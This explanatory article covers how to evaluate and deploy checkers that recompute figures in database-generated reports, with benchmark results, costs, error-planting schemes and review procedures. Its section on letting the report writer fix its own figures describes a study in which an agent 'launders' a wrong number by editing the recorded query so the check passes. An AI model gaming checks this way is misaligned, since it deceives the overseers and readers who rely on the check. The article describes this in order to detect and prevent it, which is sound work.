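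The 95% for contradicted claims may overstate how well the checker catches errors, because GPT-5 could contradict an answer in any way. In the example, it replaced the five California cities with the lowest enrolment with three entirely different cities, which is much easier to catch than $4.28 million in place of $4.82 million.

All 30 models date from 2024 or 2025. ClaimDB has a public leaderboard, but no results seem to have appeared for newer or larger models, which would probably do better. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), Claude Opus correctly answered 92.1% of 240 questions about eight new databases, counting as failures 13 questions that reviewers had thrown out as faulty. LuthorSQL's questions often name the right columns, though, which makes them easier than BIRD's.

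### Why small tables give higher scores

Theologitis and Suciu report that Thucy, with GPT-5 directing three GPT-5-mini experts, reached 94.3% accuracy on the TabFact test. The previous best was 88.7%. The version of TabFact they used has about 2,000 claims, each about a single Wikipedia table that fits easily into a model's input. Every claim is either true or false, so Thucy never had to recognise missing data.

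This provides little evidence of how well Thucy navigates many databases, which is its main purpose. Theologitis and Suciu acknowledge the mismatch. Both later helped build ClaimDB, but its published results don't include Thucy.

A query tool also has less work to do on small tables. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compares a model reasoning in text with the same model using SQL. On TabFact, Qwen3-32B scored 84.5% without SQL and 86.4% with it. On SciTab, which covers claims about tables in scientific papers and allows the answer "not enough information", it scored 66.4% without SQL and 61.5% with it. Automatically rewritten instructions raised the SciTab score with SQL to 66.2%. A company should therefore retest its checker whenever its instructions change, even if the model stays the same.

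### What a check costs

| Test | Total cost | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAR on 392 AggChecker claims | $18.12 | 4.6 cents |
| CEDAR on 100 TabFact claims | $1.46 | 1.5 cents |
| CEDAR on 50 claims about text values | $1.90 | 3.8 cents |
| Thucy on about 4,000 TabFact checks | $183.90 | About 5 cents |
| Thucy on the Seattle crime claims | | About 20 cents |

AggChecker doesn't use a language model, so it has no such fees. It checked its whole test set in 128 seconds on a laptop.

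Checking costs more when the database is more complicated. When Jayasekara and Trummer split three single-table datasets into 23 tables, CEDAR still got every claim right, but the cost rose from $1.20 to $3.70. CEDAR's prices are for old models, so they are only a rough guide.

People's time costs more than running the checker. At 5 to 20 cents a claim, checking 1,000 figures costs between $50 and $200. If 2% of the figures are wrong and the checker has CEDAR's error rates, it raises 83 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about seven hours. A more expensive model that halved the false alarms would probably save more than it added to the bill.

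### Planting errors

A company can measure its own checker by planting errors in a report whose figures someone has already verified. For the retailer, a set of planted errors might look like this (assuming that the company's definition of revenue includes cancelled orders):

| Kind of error | Planted claim | How to make it | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | "Revenue was $4.28 million" | Swap two digits | Contradicted |
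| Unit | "Revenue was $482 million" | Leave out the division by 100 | Contradicted |
| Period | "Third-quarter revenue was $4.30 million" | Use second-quarter dates | Contradicted |
| Definition | "Revenue was $4.61 million" | Leave out cancelled orders | Contradicted |
| Scope | "Company revenue was $3.42 million" | Run the query from an account that sees three regions | Contradicted |
| Baseline | "Revenue rose 5% from the second quarter" | Compare with last year instead | Contradicted |
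| Missing data | "Returns in the West fell by 5%" | Write about something the database doesn't record | Not enough information |
| None | "Revenue was $4.82 million" | Leave it alone | Confirmed |

Testing a checker on query errors requires changing the query, not just the number in the sentence. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) changed the SQL, ran it, and had the model rewrite its answer from the new result. The text, result and query then agree with each other, as they do when an agent makes the mistake itself. Replaying the query will therefore pass the error, and the company needs to find that out.

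Each copy of the report used to test a checker should contain only one planted error. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test based on companies' financial statements, does this so that it's clear which error a checker has caught or missed. It also plants errors of six sizes, from 0.5% to 20% of the original number, which shows how small an error the checker's comparison rule can catch. A rule with a tolerance of 1%, for instance, will pass every error of 0.5%.

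The planted number also has to look like its neighbours. If every other figure has two decimals and the planted one has six, a model can spot it without running a query. *FinVerBench* tests rounded and unrounded versions to separate real checking from this kind of pattern spotting. Another precaution is to pair each error with a control, a matching edit that leaves the claim true. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) does this to test methods for checking what AI agents did. For the retailer, someone could reword a sentence and make two versions, one with the wrong figure and one with the right figure. A checker that flags both is probably reacting to the new wording.

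When testing a checker, the number of correct claims matters as much as the number of errors. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), which describes a diabetes screening system, tested its fixed checks on 12 planted errors and 12 clean controls. The checks caught all 12 errors and raised no false alarms. But a checker with CEDAR's false-alarm rate would also raise no false alarms on 12 correct claims about a third of the time. Showing that a checker's false-alarm rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct claims with none flagged.

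The checker should run once, from its usual account, without access to the list of planted faults. Verdicts of "not enough information" need their own row in the results. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* counts these abstentions as errors on both planted faults and controls, so a checker can't improve its score by abstaining.

The company should then work out recall for each kind of error separately, because the mix of planted errors won't match the mix in real reports. Suppose the checker catches every copying and unit error but only 40% of definition errors. If the planted errors are split evenly among the three kinds, overall recall is 80%, but it falls to 64% in real reports if 60% of their errors are definition errors.

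### Real errors are harder to catch

Even a careful test with planted errors makes a checker look better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* compared planted and natural errors in a test of software that withholds doubtful database answers. The test used 60 planted errors of each of eight kinds. Checks with fixed rules withheld every planted error of the kinds they covered, and checks that used a model as a judge withheld 70% to 90%. But the software withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the text-to-SQL model had produced on its own.

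Part of the apparent success came from false alarms. The software had withheld between a third and two-fifths of the same answers before anyone planted an error in them. Without the unchanged controls, these false alarms would have counted as detected errors.

The rest of the gap is probably there because people plant errors they have thought of, and the checker has rules for those same errors. A model's own mistakes often come from misreading a question in a plausible way, and the checker may misread it too. The best remedy is to collect real errors as people find them and add them to the test.

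Planted errors are still a good way to expose a checker that doesn't recompute anything. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test in which AI graders marked seven copies of a project, each with one planted error. The original scored 95%, and a copy with a wrong headline result averaged 92%. Only the copy with invented data scored much lower, averaging 14%, and one grader gave even that copy full marks.

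### Finding the cause of a flag

The first step after a flag is to run the checker's saved query again on the same snapshot. If the result differs, the query was unstable or the data changed, and the flag may disappear. The checker shouldn't write a new query at this stage, because that would give it another chance to produce one that matches the report's figure.

A second checker can then check only the flagged figures. With 1,000 figures, 2% of them wrong, the first checker raises about 100 flags. If the second had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag 16 wrong figures and 7 correct ones, so 70% of the shared flags would be right. The real gain is smaller because the two checkers' errors will overlap. The other flags are worth keeping because they still include two wrong figures, but they can be reviewed later.

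Someone then has to work out the cause, because different causes need different repairs:

| Cause | What to correct |
|---|---|
| The report misstates its query's result | The report, including any figure calculated from the wrong one |
| The report's query is wrong | The report and the report writer's instructions |
| The checker misread the sentence or wrote a wrong query | The checker, and any other verdicts with the same mistake |
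| The term has two meanings | The company's definitions, and then the sentence |
| The data has changed since | The figure or its date |
| The data is wrong | The database, and every report that used it |

The wrong claims that Jo and colleagues found in published articles had varied causes. The article on American football suspensions counted three lifetime bans for repeated substance abuse, but the data showed four. Its author explained that someone had updated the data after publication. Another article said two politicians had given money to 64 candidates when the right number was 63, and the author accepted the correction. A survey summary said 13% of respondents were entirely self-taught. The correct figure was 14%, and the publisher attributed the mistake to a rounding error or a typo. All three figures were off by one, so the size of a discrepancy is little help in identifying its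 cause.

### Letting the report writer fix its own figures

It is tempting to send every flag straight back to the report writer. But an AI system that has to make a check pass can do so without correcting the figure. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tests this with research papers in which each number has a "recipe" for recomputing it. The researchers plant wrong numbers, let an agent work on the paper, and then sort the results:

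| Outcome | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Corrected | It changed the number to match the original recipe |
| Deleted | It removed the number |
| Laundered | It kept the wrong number and changed the recipe so that the check passes |
| Left | The wrong number is still there and still fails |

A laundered figure is the worst of these because it is now marked as correct. In the retailer's case, the report writer might keep "$482 million" and remove the division by 100 from the recorded query, so that replaying the query would confirm the wrong figure.

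The software should lock the recorded query before it sends the flag, then compare the corrected figure with that query's result. If the query itself is wrong, the replacement should come from a person or a fresh query. The researchers also compare every other number the agent changed with its original recipe, a sensible precaution here too. A corrected revenue figure changes the growth rate and each region's share, so the checker has to run on the whole report again.

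### Dividing the work between people and software

People and software were sharing this work before today's language models existed. In 2020, Karagiannis and colleagues built Scrutinizer for documents with hundreds of pages, such as the International Energy Agency's reports. Checking these documents often requires queries with long formulas that AggChecker couldn't express. Scrutinizer proposes parts of a query, and an expert confirms or corrects them. It learns from each answer to improve its later suggestions, and it can pick up new query patterns. According to Thinh and colleagues, Scrutinizer cut checking time by more than half.

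AggChecker needs no training by experts, but it also does better with a person involved. Jo and colleagues had eight people check six articles, alternating between AggChecker and plain SQL. With AggChecker, people checked claims about six times faster and found all the wrong claims, compared with 30% using SQL alone. Of the claims they flagged with AggChecker, 91.4% were actually wrong. The articles contained only three wrong claims, so the speed result is more reliable than the accuracy results.

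For 83% of the claims, users picked one of the first five queries that AggChecker suggested. This is useful for designing a checker today because choosing the right query from a short list is much quicker than writing one, and people who know the business can do it even if they don't know SQL.

A flag should include the sentence in question, the report's value and the checker's value, the definition the checker used, and a plain description of each query. The question to the reviewer should be narrow, such as "Does revenue include cancelled orders?" Whoever answers it should save the answer with the company's definitions, or the same flag will come back next quarter.

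### When to hold a report

Some flags justify holding back the report, but an automatic hold works only if false alarms are rare. Singh and Sharma's system never shows a figure that fails to match its evidence query. That is reasonable for replay, which seldom flags a correct figure. But if the checker writes fresh queries and has CEDAR's false-alarm rate, a rule that holds the report for any flag has an 83% chance of holding back a report whose 20 figures are all correct.

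The retailer could therefore hold a report automatically when replay fails, and have a person decide what to do about flags from fresh queries. That decision depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a flag has an 18% chance of being right and a delay costs $500. If a wrong revenue figure would cost $10,000 to correct, the expected loss from publishing it is $1,800, so the delay is worthwhile. For a minor figure that would cost $100 to correct, the expected loss is $18, and the retailer can publish the report without that figure or mark it as unchecked.

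A verdict of "not enough information" shouldn't count as a pass. *DIASENTINEL* uses a model to check whether the evidence supports each claim, but its software treats "uncertain" as a pass. Three of the four unsupported claims that got through did so for that reason. If the checker can't confirm an important figure, a person should check it before the report goes out. Less important figures can be printed with a note that nobody has confirmed them.

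People investigate the figures a checker flags, so the company will soon know its precision. It won't learn about false confirmations unless someone also checks a random sample of the confirmed figures. If 2% of confirmed figures are wrong, checking 50 a month should find about 12 errors in a year, which the company can correct and add to its next test.
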